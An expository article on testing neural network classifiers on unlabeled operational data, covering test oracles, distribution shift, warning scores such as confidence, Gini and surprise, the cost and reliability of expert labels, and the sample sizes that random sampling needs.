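# The cost of expert labels when testing neural networks on unlabeled operational data

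## When a neural network has to be tested on unlabeled data

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs by the kind of object they show, head scans into "bleeding" or "no bleeding", or emails into "spam" or "not spam". Instead of writing its rules by hand, developers adjust its internal parameters until its outputs fit a large set of examples with known answers, called the training data. They then measure how often it is right on further examples. An organization that later uses the classifier runs it on different data. It can usually collect thousands of its own inputs at little cost, because its ordinary work produces them, but they come without the correct answers. Each answer has to come from a specialist, a laboratory test or waiting to see the outcome. To test the classifier, the organization has to decide which few inputs to pay to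 have labeled, and work out what it can conclude from them about the rest.

### Outputs, labels and oracles

A classifier with k classes estimates the probability that an input x belongs to each class. The k estimates add up to 1, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest one. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, write this as f(x) = arg max p(y = i | x), where i runs over the classes. If a network with three classes returns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for a photograph, it predicts the first class. Nobody can tell from these three numbers whether that prediction is correct.

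In software engineering, a test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behavior from its incorrect behavior. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), gives this definition and traces the term to William Howden in 1978. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, use the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. To accept its answer of "no" for 1900, a tester must know that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. This oracle costs nothing because the calendar rule is public and simple. Most programs have no such rule available, and the difficulty of reliably judging their outputs is called the oracle problem. Where automation fails, a person has to inspect the outputs one by one, and Barr and colleagues treat the cost of this work as a separate problem.

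The difficulty is acute with neural networks because people write some programs precisely to get answers they do not have, as Elaine Weyuker discussed in 1982 in her work on "non-testable" programs. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) apply this point to machine learning in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers. If a hospital had a cheap and reliable way to compute whether a tumor is malignant, it would use that instead of a network. The oracle is therefore nearly always slower, more expensive or later than the network under test. It may be an expert, a panel, a biopsy, or an event such as a patient's return to hospital. The correct output it gives for an input is called a label. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, remarks that in machine learning the data take over the role of the oracle. This is true of the labeled examples that developers use for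 training and testing, but it does not help with data that nobody has labeled yet.

Software testers have developed techniques that partly make up for a missing oracle, and some of them also work on neural networks. Metamorphic testing checks whether the outputs of two related runs are consistent. For example, rotating a scan by two degrees should not change the diagnosis. In differential testing, the tester runs two programs that should agree and investigates every disagreement. Both techniques can expose failures (inputs on which the output is wrong) without labels, but neither measures accuracy. A network that calls every scan benign passes the rotation test, and differential testing misses mistakes that both networks make, which can happen when their training data is similar.

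Testers can also ask a large language model to judge the network's output. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of language models used as oracles in software testing, and in just over half of them the verdict rests on no specification. They recommend asking what one could cite to defend the verdict, and sometimes the only basis is what the judging model learned in training. A strong general model may well be right more often than the small network under test, and a tester may be able to afford to run it on a thousand inputs even if running it on every scan would cost too much. But its answers are still predictions, and someone has to measure their error rate against labels.

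### A network that moves and a network from a supplier

*DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) describes two situations in which a neural network has to be tested on unlabeled data. In the first, an organization moves a network it has trained and tested to a new setting, such as another factory or another make of camera. It still has the training data and full access to the network's internals, and lacks only labels for data from the new setting. In the second, an organization takes a ready-made network from a third party. It then often has only black-box access, which means it can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the internal values or the training data.

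Li and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to adopt a network for sorting MRI images into malignant and benign. A foreign company trained the network on proprietary data. The hospital's patients and equipment settings differ from those in the training data, so it has to check the network on local images. It can collect plenty of these by scanning patients and volunteers. But to find out what an image really shows, it needs experts, laboratory tests and sometimes a biopsy, which is an invasive procedure.

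A hospital in Plovdiv, Bulgaria, was in a similar position in 2025. It had bought BrainScan, a Polish program with European regulatory approval for detecting strokes and bleeding on head CT scans. The manufacturer does not disclose the network's architecture, its training data or the score at which the program flags a scan. Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan in the Interpretation of Non-Contrast Head*, ran it on 1,419 scans from 1,260 emergency patients. Two radiologists read every scan and resolved their disagreements together, and the researchers also used follow-up images and the later course of the illness where available. By this standard, 201 scans came from patients with an ischemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked artery. BrainScan flagged 119 of them, a sensitivity of 59.2%, and raised two false alarms among the other 1,218 scans.

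In total, 1,335 of the 1,419 outputs were correct, an accuracy of 94.1%, even though the program missed four in ten strokes. A program that never flagged anything would have been 85.8% accurate.

Halil and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to the manufacturer's default threshold, because in their analysis a much lower one would have caught 86.1% of the strokes without any additional false alarms. The claim about false alarms is weak. They had entered a score of zero for every stroke-free scan that the program left unflagged, so lowering the threshold could not add false alarms in their data, even if it might in practice. They also do not compare the 59.2% with a figure from the manufacturer, so the study is evidence of how the program performs in Plovdiv, which is what the hospital needed to know, but not of a decline in performance.

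### Why the supplier's score does not settle the matter

A supplier will normally have tested its network on labeled examples that it kept out of training. The score is a sound estimate of how the network will do on more data of the same kind, but accuracy can drop even when new data closely resembles the old. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) showed this with new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used to compare classifiers for about a decade. The team drew new pictures from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions, producing 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the model with the best original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

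Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the lower scores on the new test images. Sampling error was too small to explain the drop, because with 10,000 images the 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either way. Developers might also have tuned their models to the old test images over the years, which would inflate the old scores. But the newest models lost the least accuracy, when this explanation predicts they would lose the most. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test set went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the gain was about 1.7 points. The third explanation was a difference between the two sets of images, and the team concluded that the new ones were slightly harder.

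Later work largely bore this out for ImageNet. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, remeasured how readily people accept each picture as an example of its class, and corrected a statistical bias in how the replication had controlled for that measure. The correction left only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained. The practical difficulty for a buyer remains, because differences in image selection that a careful team had tried hard to avoid were enough to move accuracy by about eight points. The models with the best scores on the original test nearly always had the best scores on the new one. A supplier's score may therefore help a buyer choose between networks but still mislead about how often the chosen one will fail.

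Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data it receives in use. Its effects are best documented in medicine, where two hospitals differ much more than two batches of pictures from the same website. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 studies of prediction models from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic patient records. The review uses the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a positive case above a negative one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.77 for its model of which patients will miss an appointment, but a 2025 study of 92,457 outpatients at one site, JPS Health Network, found 0.58.

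Epic's sepsis model shows how much performance can depend on the site. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but outside studies found a pooled value of 0.65, with single hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic's patient deterioration index performed almost exactly as reported, at 0.79 against 0.80. These machine learning models are not necessarily neural networks, and AUROC is not accuracy, but the buyer faces the same difficulty. Nothing in the supplier's figures indicated beforehand which model would perform as reported at other hospitals.

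Studies of image classifiers show the same pattern, with smaller average losses. For commercial systems that detect bleeding in the brain, the meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports that sensitivity fell by a mean of 0.077 between controlled studies and clinical routine, and by 0.134 for epidural bleeds. A change of equipment alone can reduce performance far more. In *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model*, a model for spotting antibiotic-resistant bacteria scored 0.833 on the instrument it was built for, but between 0.45 and 0.54 on data from three other platforms, which is no better than guessing. The European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics therefore recommends, in *ESR Essentials*, that radiology departments validate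 AI tools on data that reflect their own protocols and patients, even when the tools carry the European CE mark. Following this sensible recommendation requires labels for the local data.

### The formal problem and its two aims

In Li and colleagues' formulation, a tester has a trained network and an operational pool of N unlabeled inputs from where the network is used. The budget covers n labels, where n is far smaller than N. The tester chooses n inputs from the pool, obtains their labels, and draws a conclusion about the whole pool.

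For each input i, let zᵢ be 1 if the network's output matches the label and 0 if it does not. The operational accuracy is the average of these values over the pool, A = (1/N) Σ zᵢ. The tester can get all N predictions almost at once, because running the network takes little computation, but each zᵢ is unknown until input i is labeled.

This notation counts all failures alike. In Plovdiv, a missed stroke and a false alarm would each have zᵢ = 0. Sensitivity is the average of zᵢ over only the inputs whose true class is "stroke", and nobody knows which inputs those are before labelling. Rare classes are therefore harder to test than one would expect from the formula for A.

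A tester can use the n labels to estimate A with as little error as possible, or to find as many failures (inputs with zᵢ = 0) as possible. Suppose the network is right on 92% of a pool of 10,000 inputs, which leaves 800 failures, and the budget is 200 labels. A random sample will contain 16 failures on average. The 184 correct outputs are as informative as the 16 wrong ones for estimating A, but they are wasted labels for a tester who wants failures. If that tester labels only suspicious inputs and the network is wrong on half of them, the sample yields 100 failures, but its 50% accuracy is not a valid estimate of the pool's 92%.

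Programmers test ordinary software in two ways: debug testing, which looks for inputs that make a program fail so that they can repair it, and operational testing, which measures how well the program performs on the inputs that occur in use. Li and colleagues argue that neural networks call for operational testing. A network's outputs are only probably correct, so some errors are normal, and each matters less than a bug in a hand-written program. A single failure also gives little help with repair, because nobody can tell from the neurons why it happened.

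Aghababaeyan and colleagues pursue the other aim and offer an answer to the objection about repair. Many failures share an underlying cause, called a fault, so the researchers group misclassified images by their visual features and treat each group as the result of one fault. Developers can then add similar images to the training data and retrain the network without having to understand its neurons. The groups are only an estimate of the faults, because failures that look alike can have different causes.

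Whether to look for failures or estimate overall rates first depends largely on what the tester can do afterwards. A developer can retrain the network, while a hospital with a closed product cannot, although it still has some use for knowing where failures lie. In the Plovdiv scans, BrainScan detected 79.1% of strokes involving the frontal lobe and 57.1% of those involving the cerebellum, though the second figure is based on few cases and has a wide margin of error. A neurologist who suspects a stroke in the cerebellum would therefore have reason to be even less reassured if the program flags nothing. To decide whether to buy the program at all, the hospital needs the overall rates.

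### Confidence, the Gini score and surprise

Either aim would be easier to reach if the tester knew in advance which outputs were doubtful. Many methods for reducing the number of labels needed therefore start from a warning score, a number that the tester can compute without labels and that should be higher where the network is more likely to be wrong.

The simplest candidate is confidence, the largest of the class probabilities. For the photograph with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is 0.5. High confidence should go with correct outputs, so the warning score is 1 minus the confidence, and in practice testers start with the least confident predictions. They need only the top probability for each input, so black-box access is enough if the supplier's interface returns it.

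The Gini score takes the other classes into account as well. Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who adopt it from earlier work by Feng and colleagues, define it as 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities:

Gini(x) = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

In the example, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so the score is 0.62. A network that puts all the probability on one class gets a score of 0, and one that spreads it evenly over three classes gets 0.67, the maximum for three classes. Confidence and Gini can rank inputs differently. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the same confidence as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, but the Gini scores are 0.5 and 0.625. With only two classes, the two scores rank inputs the same way, because the Gini formula reduces to 2p(1 − p), which falls as the larger probability p rises from 0.5 to 1. A hospital sorting scans into malignant and benign would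 label the same images first under either score. The Gini score requires all the class probabilities, but no access to the network's internals.

Surprise requires access to the network's internal values. Every neuron produces a number for a given input, and the numbers from one layer, such as the last one before the output, form a list that represents the input. Surprise is the distance between this list and the lists that the training examples produce, or in the simplest version, the distance to the nearest one. A large value means that, judging by these values, the training data contained nothing much like this input. Computing surprise also requires the training data, so it suits a developer who moves a network from one site to another, but the buyer of a closed network cannot use it.

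Even the scores that need only the network's outputs sometimes cannot be computed. BrainScan returns a flag and a single number for each condition, and Halil and colleagues had no number for some of the strokes it missed.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite an experiment in which scores based on output probabilities correlated moderately to strongly with failures, but they add that the scores become unreliable when the network has had too little training. Li and colleagues found a related weakness when they divided the pool by confidence and sampled from each part. The method did very well with a network that suited the operational data but drastically worse with one that did not, which is a problem because people test when they suspect a poor fit.

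The Plovdiv figures give an idea of this. The median score was 0.79 for the strokes that BrainScan found and 0.18 for the missed strokes that had a score available. If the score is read as the probability of a stroke, 0.18 means 0.82 confidence in "no stroke", so the program's confidence was typically about as high when it missed a stroke as when it found one. This reading is rough, because the manufacturer does not disclose how it calibrated the scores. Still, only about a quarter of the missed cases had scores above 0.35, and the rest were well below the uncertain middle of the scale.

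Surprise does not use the output probabilities, and Li and colleagues expect a network's internal representation to remain more stable than its predictions when the data drift. But surprise measures how unfamiliar an input is, and a network can be right about a very unfamiliar input or wrong about one that closely resembles its training data.

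## What a correct label costs

A tester can use a warning score to choose which inputs to check, but someone still has to supply the correct output to determine whether the network was right. That label costs from less than four cents for a rectangle around a car to several hundred dollars for an outline of the blood vessels in a liver.

### The parts of the price

Suppose that k experts each spend t hours on an input, at w dollars an hour. They disagree on a share d of the inputs, and settling one disagreement costs s. Some labels also require a physical test or a run on special equipment, at a price p. If setting up the work costs F, the bill for n labels is

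C = F + n (k·t·w + d·s + p)

There is less evidence on t than one would expect. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, complain that studies of medical imaging rarely report how long an image took to label. Where figures exist, the average hides a wide spread. In *On the construction of a large-scale database*, specialists in nuclear medicine outlined the areas of poor blood supply on 1,500 lung studies. They took 3.5 minutes per study on average, but half the studies took less than 1.7 minutes and a quarter took more than about 4.5.

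Testers pay for several experts when they do not trust a single opinion. For the *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), the organizers recruited 17 specialists from four countries, and three radiologists independently reviewed each chest X-ray. In *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation* (2026), Klees, Heller and Rottmann use street scenes in which at least 11 people judged every object, because blur, distance or a parked van often makes its class unclear. The label for such an object gives each class's share of the votes, for instance 8 of 11 for "pedestrian" and 3 of 11 for "cyclist", and each extra vote costs as much as the first.

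Resolving disagreements then takes a meeting or the time of someone more senior. *S-Chain* (2025), a collection of labeled brain images, avoided some of that work by excluding annotations on which its physicians reached no consensus. A tester who drops disputed inputs measures accuracy on the easier part of the pool.

Some labels require a physical test such as a biopsy. A biopsy carries some risk, so doctors perform it on patients they already suspect of having cancer. A tester who relies on biopsies will therefore have labels for suspicious cases and hardly any for the rest, whatever the budget. Equipment can also be the main expense. Aghababaeyan and colleagues mention flight simulators, self-driving cars and medical devices, where the cost of each run limits the number of tests.

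Other labels mainly take time to obtain. A hospital learns for free whether a patient returns within 30 days, but it has to wait 30 days to find out. While it waits, it has to leave the network idle or use it untested, and its patients or scanners may change.

Privacy rules raise w because they keep hospital data away from the cheapest labelers. At the National Medical Center in Seoul, where Kim, Chang and colleagues worked, doctors label eye images for signs of diabetic damage on a platform inside the hospital's network. The team set its batches at 50 images because two ophthalmologists could manage about that many, and eight batches brought the collection to 481. In the researchers' view, the doctors' availability is what limits labeling there, since patients come first and the hospital cannot simply buy more of the doctors' time.

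The set-up cost F covers instructions, software, recruitment and training. Experts spent more than ten hours writing the grading criteria for one legal task in *ExpertLongBench* (2025), a test of long answers by language models. The lung-scan project started with eight junior doctors and lost five because their labels were unsatisfactory or their schedules did not allow them to continue.

### Prices from medicine, driving and office work

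Reading text takes the least time of the medical tasks. *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) timed eight radiologists at Heidelberg while they extracted 14 facts from each of 2,923 written reports on CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. Marking up images takes much longer. For the *Hepatic Vessel Map (HVM)*, a junior radiologist spent an average of 1.5 hours per liver scan correcting a computer's draft, and a senior colleague spent another half hour on the final review.

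*Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* values a radiologist's time at $284 an hour, or $4.74 a minute, which is the median pay of American radiologists, $568,327, divided by 2,000 working hours. The dollar figures for lung and liver scans in the table below use this rate. They are too high where a junior doctor does the work or where salaries are lower than in the United States.

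For driving scenes, *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues, 2025) estimates 7 seconds for each rectangle around an object and uses the $0.036 price from Amazon's labelling service. The 70,000 training images of the Berkeley DeepDrive collection contain 1,286,871 such objects, or about 18 per image. *ToosiCubix* (2025) gives the time to place a three-dimensional box around a vehicle, and *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (2026) repeats a 2016 figure for outlining everything in a city street down to the pixel. The last row of the table comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of language models on professional work such as legal documents, spreadsheets and presentations.

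| Label | Expert time | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 facts from one CT report | 40 seconds | €0.42 | Fink and colleagues |
| Outlines on one lung study | 3.5 minutes | about $17 | *On the construction of a large-scale database* |
| Vessels and tumors in one liver scan | 2 hours | up to $568 | *Hepatic Vessel Map* |
| One rectangle in a driving image | 7 seconds | $0.036 | Griffin and colleagues |
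| All rectangles in a driving image | about 2 minutes | $0.66 | Griffin and colleagues |
| One vehicle in three dimensions | 70 seconds | not stated | *ToosiCubix* |
| Every pixel of a city street | 90 minutes | not stated | *Do Instance Priors Help* |
| One grading of a long work product | 109 minutes | $86 | Patwardhan and colleagues |

Public price lists are becoming a less reliable guide to what labels cost. The AWS labeling service described in the help page *3D Point Cloud Task types* closed to new customers on July 30, 2026, according to a notice on that page.

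### A full budget

GDPval shows what such prices add up to. In the part that OpenAI published there are 220 tasks from 44 occupations. For each one, a professional in that occupation receives the original request, together with unmarked pieces of work by a model and by a human expert, and ranks them. The researchers had each model attempt each task three times and had three people grade each attempt:

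- gradings per model: 220 × 3 × 3 = 1,980
- time: 1,980 × 109 minutes ≈ 3,600 hours, nearly two working years
- money: 1,980 × $86 ≈ $170,000

The paper covers seven models, which brings the total to about $1.2 million before any set-up cost. The set-up was considerable, because professionals wrote the tasks and each of the 1,320 tasks in the full set went through an average of five human reviews. Both factors in the calculation are uncertain. The $86 is based on median wages, but the experts had 14 years of experience on average and would normally charge more. The 109 minutes were measured when a grader saw a task for the first time, and grading the same task again is probably faster.

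With one attempt and one grader per task, the cost per model would fall to about $19,000. The additional $151,000 pays for a steadier verdict on the same 220 tasks.

Grades of this kind also can't be reused across models the way ordinary labels can. Once a radiologist has established that a scan shows a stroke, the hospital can use that label to test any network. A grade applies only to one piece of work by one model, so the tester has to pay for new grades when testing another model. *ExpertLongBench* partly avoids this by having experts write a checklist and a reference answer that stay the same for all models, though a person or a program must still compare each new answer with them.

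Some teams spend less on graders. *FrontierFinance* (2026), which tests models on building financial spreadsheets, used human graders for only 10 of its 25 tasks. A finance expert graded the spreadsheets made by humans, while trained annotators with two to three years of experience graded those made by language models. Any difference between the human and model scores may therefore be partly due to the difference in graders.

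### Skipping labels at Hyundai

*Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to cut labelling costs at Hyundai, which was developing a network that assigns every pixel of a road image to one of 12 classes, such as vehicle, white lane marking or road surface. To test the network, people had to color in the same regions by hand. Hyundai keeps its labelling costs confidential, so the paper uses Google's public price at the time, $0.87 for each region that one worker outlines. At that price, an image with five to ten regions, each outlined by three workers for reliability, costs between $13 and $26. One second of video, or 24 images, costs roughly $300 to $600, and the test set of 2,186 images would cost between $29,000 and $57,000.

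The team aimed to label only the images that looked unfamiliar to the network. Their warning score was surprise, measured with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the network's internal values normally vary together. Calculating it requires only a stored average and a table of covariances, so the team could score about 55,000 pixels a second, compared with 249 using an earlier version of the score.

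They then simulated a tester who skips the least surprising images and accepts the network's output on them as correct. Hyundai had labeled all the images, so the team could check what this tester would have missed. They scored the network's output by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the network's region and the human's region overlap, divided by the total area the two cover. A perfect match has an IoU of 1, and the team counted an image as a failure for a class when the IoU was below 0.5.

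For vehicles, lanes and road markings, the tester could skip up to half of the images, and fewer than 5% of the skipped ones were failures. When the tester skipped 40% of the images, their average IoU for vehicles was almost 0.9. The loss grew when the threshold was stricter than 0.5.

Whether the inaccuracy is negligible, as Kim, Feldt and colleagues call it, depends on how good the network is. If a tester skips half the images and 5% of those are failures, the reported failure rate is 2.5 percentage points too low. That misses an eighth of the failures for a network that fails on 20% of images, and half of them for one that fails on 5%. The error always makes the network look better than it is, because the tester only mistakes failures for successes. Labelling a small random sample of the skipped images would show how large the error is.

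The result also may not apply to other networks or datasets. The researchers needed the labels they were trying to avoid collecting to know that they could safely skip half, and they suggest a pilot study for each new network. They did not repeat the labelling experiment on a later, larger collection of road images, on which their networks reached an average IoU of only 0.38 to 0.44 for vehicle bodies.

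More recent studies often try to speed up labeling by giving the expert a computer's draft to correct. In *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications* (2026), this reduced the time needed to label microscope images of steel by an average of 78%. *MiroSCOPE*, a program for labeling tissue images, saved an estimated 76 minutes per image. But when Kim, Chang and colleagues tested drafts on 36 eye images, they found no significant difference in time between doctors who started from a draft and doctors who started from nothing. Those with a draft did find more lesions, mostly tiny bulges in blood vessels that are easy to overlook. A plausible explanation for the similar times is that a draft saves doctors some drawing, but deciding whether a faint spot is a lesion takes as long as before.

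Drafts are also riskier in a test than in training. An expert who starts from a computer's answer may leave its mistakes uncorrected, and if the draft comes from the network under test, the test will count those mistakes as correct. Apparently for this reason, *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks for Tumors* used computer drafts for its 14 training patients but had two expert radiologists label the 8 test patients from scratch and settle their differences by consensus. Labels for testing can therefore cost more than labels for training on the same kind of scan.

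### Do labels really limit evaluation?

Most research on reducing labelling costs rests on an argument that its authors rarely set out in full:

1. The tester does not know the correct outputs for the operational pool.
2. Scores from earlier tests do not settle how accurate the network is on this pool.
3. Only costly sources supply correct outputs.
4. Cheap substitutes are not accurate enough to take their place.

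If all four statements hold, the number of labels a tester can afford limits what the tester can find out. The first is true by definition, because the pool of operational data arrives unlabeled. Simulated street scenes can be labeled automatically because the simulator places every car, but they are not operational data. The drop in accuracy on new test images and the uneven record of Epic's hospital models support the second.

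The claim that only costly sources supply correct outputs is the weakest of the four, because it fails for whole classes of tasks. When a network writes a program, the tester can run it on test cases and see whether it returns the right results. When a network writes a proof in a formal language, a proof checker verifies every step. People still have to write the test cases, which may be incomplete, or confirm that the formal statement captures the intended problem, but they do this only once per problem, however many answers they check. In the formula, the expense moves from the price of each label into F.

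Other outcomes are recorded routinely, without expert labeling. A clinic's appointment book shows who came, which is why the outside study of Epic's no-show model could be so large. But these labels arrive late, and acting on a prediction can change the outcome. If the clinic telephones everyone whom the model flags, some of them will come after all, and correct predictions will look like false alarms. The same can happen when a sepsis warning leads to early treatment that prevents the sepsis.

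Whether labeling is costly also depends on the size of the test. At $0.66 an image, labeling driving images with rectangles costs $132 for 200 images and $6,600 for 10,000, a small expense for a car manufacturer. Pixel-level labels for the same 200 images would take 300 hours.

Whether cheap substitutes for human labels are good enough depends on the task, and the answer is changing quickly. Griffin and colleagues used existing vision models to draw 3.4 million rectangles for $1.18 in computing time, compared with $124,000 at the labelling service. On the driving images, the best of these models reached an F1 score of 0.499 against human labels, where 1 is a complete match. The researchers then used human labels to judge the detectors they had trained on the models' rectangles.

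So the argument is sound where a correct answer requires expert judgment, an invasive test or a long wait, as it does for the hospital in Plovdiv, but it is weak for a company that tests a network on writing code.

### When the experts are wrong

So far the label has counted as the truth. Suppose instead that experts err on 3% of the inputs, that the network is right on 98%, and that there are two classes. The network's output matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

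0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.951

The experts' mistakes make the test understate the network's accuracy by almost three points, and even a perfect network would score only 97%. They distort the list of failures more. Among 1,000 inputs, the tester will record about 49 mismatches, of which 29 are mistakes by the experts and fewer than 20 are real network failures. A developer who studies these cases to improve the network will spend most of the time on inputs the network got right.

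If the tester knows the experts' error rate e, and the experts' errors are independent of the network's, the tester can correct the measured accuracy q. The true accuracy is (q − e)/(1 − 2e), which in the example gives 0.98 again. But networks and experts tend to mislabel the same blurred scans. In the extreme case, the experts make the same mistake as the network on all 20 of its failures, and err on 10 other inputs that the network labels correctly. The measured accuracy is then 99%, but the test misses all 20 real failures, and the 10 failures it reports are all false.

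To learn e, somebody has to check the experts against a better oracle, which is hard to do cleanly. Fink and colleagues found that their radiologists got all 14 facts right in 95.0% of reports. The reference was a table that a rule-based program had extracted from the reports. Two senior radiologists corrected only the entries the program had marked as invalid, so some of the 5% may be the program's mistakes. The same design favors the combination of that program and a language model, which scored 98.5%.

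The usual remedy is a vote. If three people label an input independently and each errs 10% of the time on a two-way question, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Reducing the error rate from 10% to 2.8% triples the cost. A tester can get the same result for less by asking two people first and a third only if they disagree. If each person is wrong 10% of the time, the first two disagree on 18% of the inputs, so an input needs 2.18 opinions on average. Five voters would bring the error rate below 1%.

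Long answers are harder to judge. In GDPval, two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time. If every comparison had two options, one of them right, and graders erred independently, each grader would be wrong in about 18% of cases and a majority of three in about 8%. But many of these comparisons probably have no single right answer, because the graders also weighed style and layout.

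All of this arithmetic assumes that labelers err independently. Suppose instead that each labeler errs 10% of the time, but half of those errors fall on the same 5% of inputs, which mislead everyone. Three labelers then produce a wrong majority on 5.8% of inputs instead of 2.8%, and adding more labelers can't reduce the error rate below 5%. Looking for disagreement among the labelers doesn't reveal these shared errors, because they all give the same wrong label on the misleading inputs.

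*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a real case in which careful labelers all make the same error. They place three-dimensional boxes around vehicles by fitting them to measurements from a rotating laser scanner. The box is supposed to show the vehicle's position at one fixed moment, but the scanner takes 100 milliseconds to rotate and may hit the vehicle at any point during that time. A car at 108 km/h travels three meters in 100 milliseconds. Labelers who fit the box to the laser points will therefore agree closely with one another even though their boxes are wrong. High agreement between experts is evidence of consistent work and only indirect evidence of correct labels, though papers often offer it as proof of quality.

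### Difficult inputs, worse labels

Many methods for reducing the number of labels needed pick the inputs on which the network is least certain, and people often find these inputs difficult too. According to Kim, Chang and colleagues, a system that selects uncertain eye images for relabelling in practice selects those on which expert graders disagree. They cite earlier work by Krause and colleagues, in which the same prediction could count as correct or as an error depending on the expert.

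In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) tested how much harm labeling errors do. Uy trained logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on three small public tables: measurements of 569 breast tumors, 1,372 banknotes and 19,020 telescope signals. Each run started with 20 correct labels and added more in batches of five until it had 120, choosing inputs either at random or by how close they were to the classifier's decision boundary. Uy flipped some of the added labels. In one version, every added label had the same chance of being wrong. In the other, a label was more likely to be wrong the less certain a separate reference model was about the input. The average error rate over the whole pool was the same in both versions.

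With correct labels, choosing uncertain inputs was better than choosing at random on all three tables, by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points of balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) over the whole range of budgets. For the breast tumors, errors concentrated on difficult inputs reduced this advantage by about one point more than evenly spread errors did, at error rates from 2.5% to 20%. Uy found no such effect for the banknotes or telescope signals. The average advantage remained on all three tables even with 30% of labels wrong.

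Uy also asked why the breast tumor results suffered. Selecting uncertain inputs might collect more wrong labels, or wrong labels near the boundary might do more harm than the same number elsewhere. Uy adjusted the evenly spread errors so that both versions collected about the same share of wrong labels, and found no reliable sign that errors near the boundary did more harm. In two comparisons on the telescope data, they appeared to do less.

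These results are reassuring for people who train small models on tables, but they are weaker evidence about testing. The label noise was synthetic rather than produced by human labelers, and none of the models were neural networks. More importantly, a classifier in training can average over a few wrong labels, whereas each wrong label in a test becomes an error in the results. Suppose experts label 200 suspicious inputs for a tester, the network is wrong on half of them, and the experts err on 10% of each half. If the labeling question has two possible answers, the tester will count 100 failures, which is the correct total, but 10 of those will be correct outputs and 10 real failures will be missing.

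Difficult inputs also take longer to label. In a small timing study with two radiologists, *Hybrid intelligence in medical image segmentation* reports 8 to 10 minutes for outlining a standard scan by hand and 10 to 15 minutes for a difficult one. Uy recommends repeated labelling or a more senior expert where labels for uncertain inputs may be unreliable, which raises the cost further. Research on selecting inputs usually measures savings by the number of labels. If a method needs half as many labels as a random sample but each takes 1.4 times as long, it saves 30% of the experts' time. If each input also needs a second expert, the method takes 40% more expert time than the random sample with one expert per input.

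## How many labels a random sample needs

The simplest way to use a labeling budget is simple random sampling, which means drawing n inputs from the operational pool, each with the same chance of selection, and having them labeled. The share of correct outputs in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the operational accuracy A, meaning that its average over repeated samples equals A. This holds for any network, even one with misleading confidence scores, and requires only black-box access. A more complex method is worth using only if it estimates A more accurately with the same number of labels.

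### From labels to a margin of error

A randomly drawn output is correct (zᵢ = 1) with probability A and wrong (zᵢ = 0) with probability 1 − A. Its squared distance from A is (1 − A)² in the first case and A² in the second, which averages to A(1 − A). Taking the mean of n independent draws divides this by n:

Variance = A(1 − A)/n

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, use this formula as the baseline for testing neural networks. About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 times the square root of the variance, so the margin of error is

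m = 1.96 √(A(1 − A)/n)

With an accuracy of 95% and 200 labels, the margin is 3.0 percentage points. Solving for n, the number of labels needed for a chosen margin m, gives n = 1.96² A(1 − A)/m², where A is the accuracy. For a margin of one point, n is 38,416 × A(1 − A), a calculation that also appears in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026). At 95% accuracy, that is 1,825 labels. Because m is squared, halving the margin takes four times as many labels, so a margin of half a point requires about 7,300.

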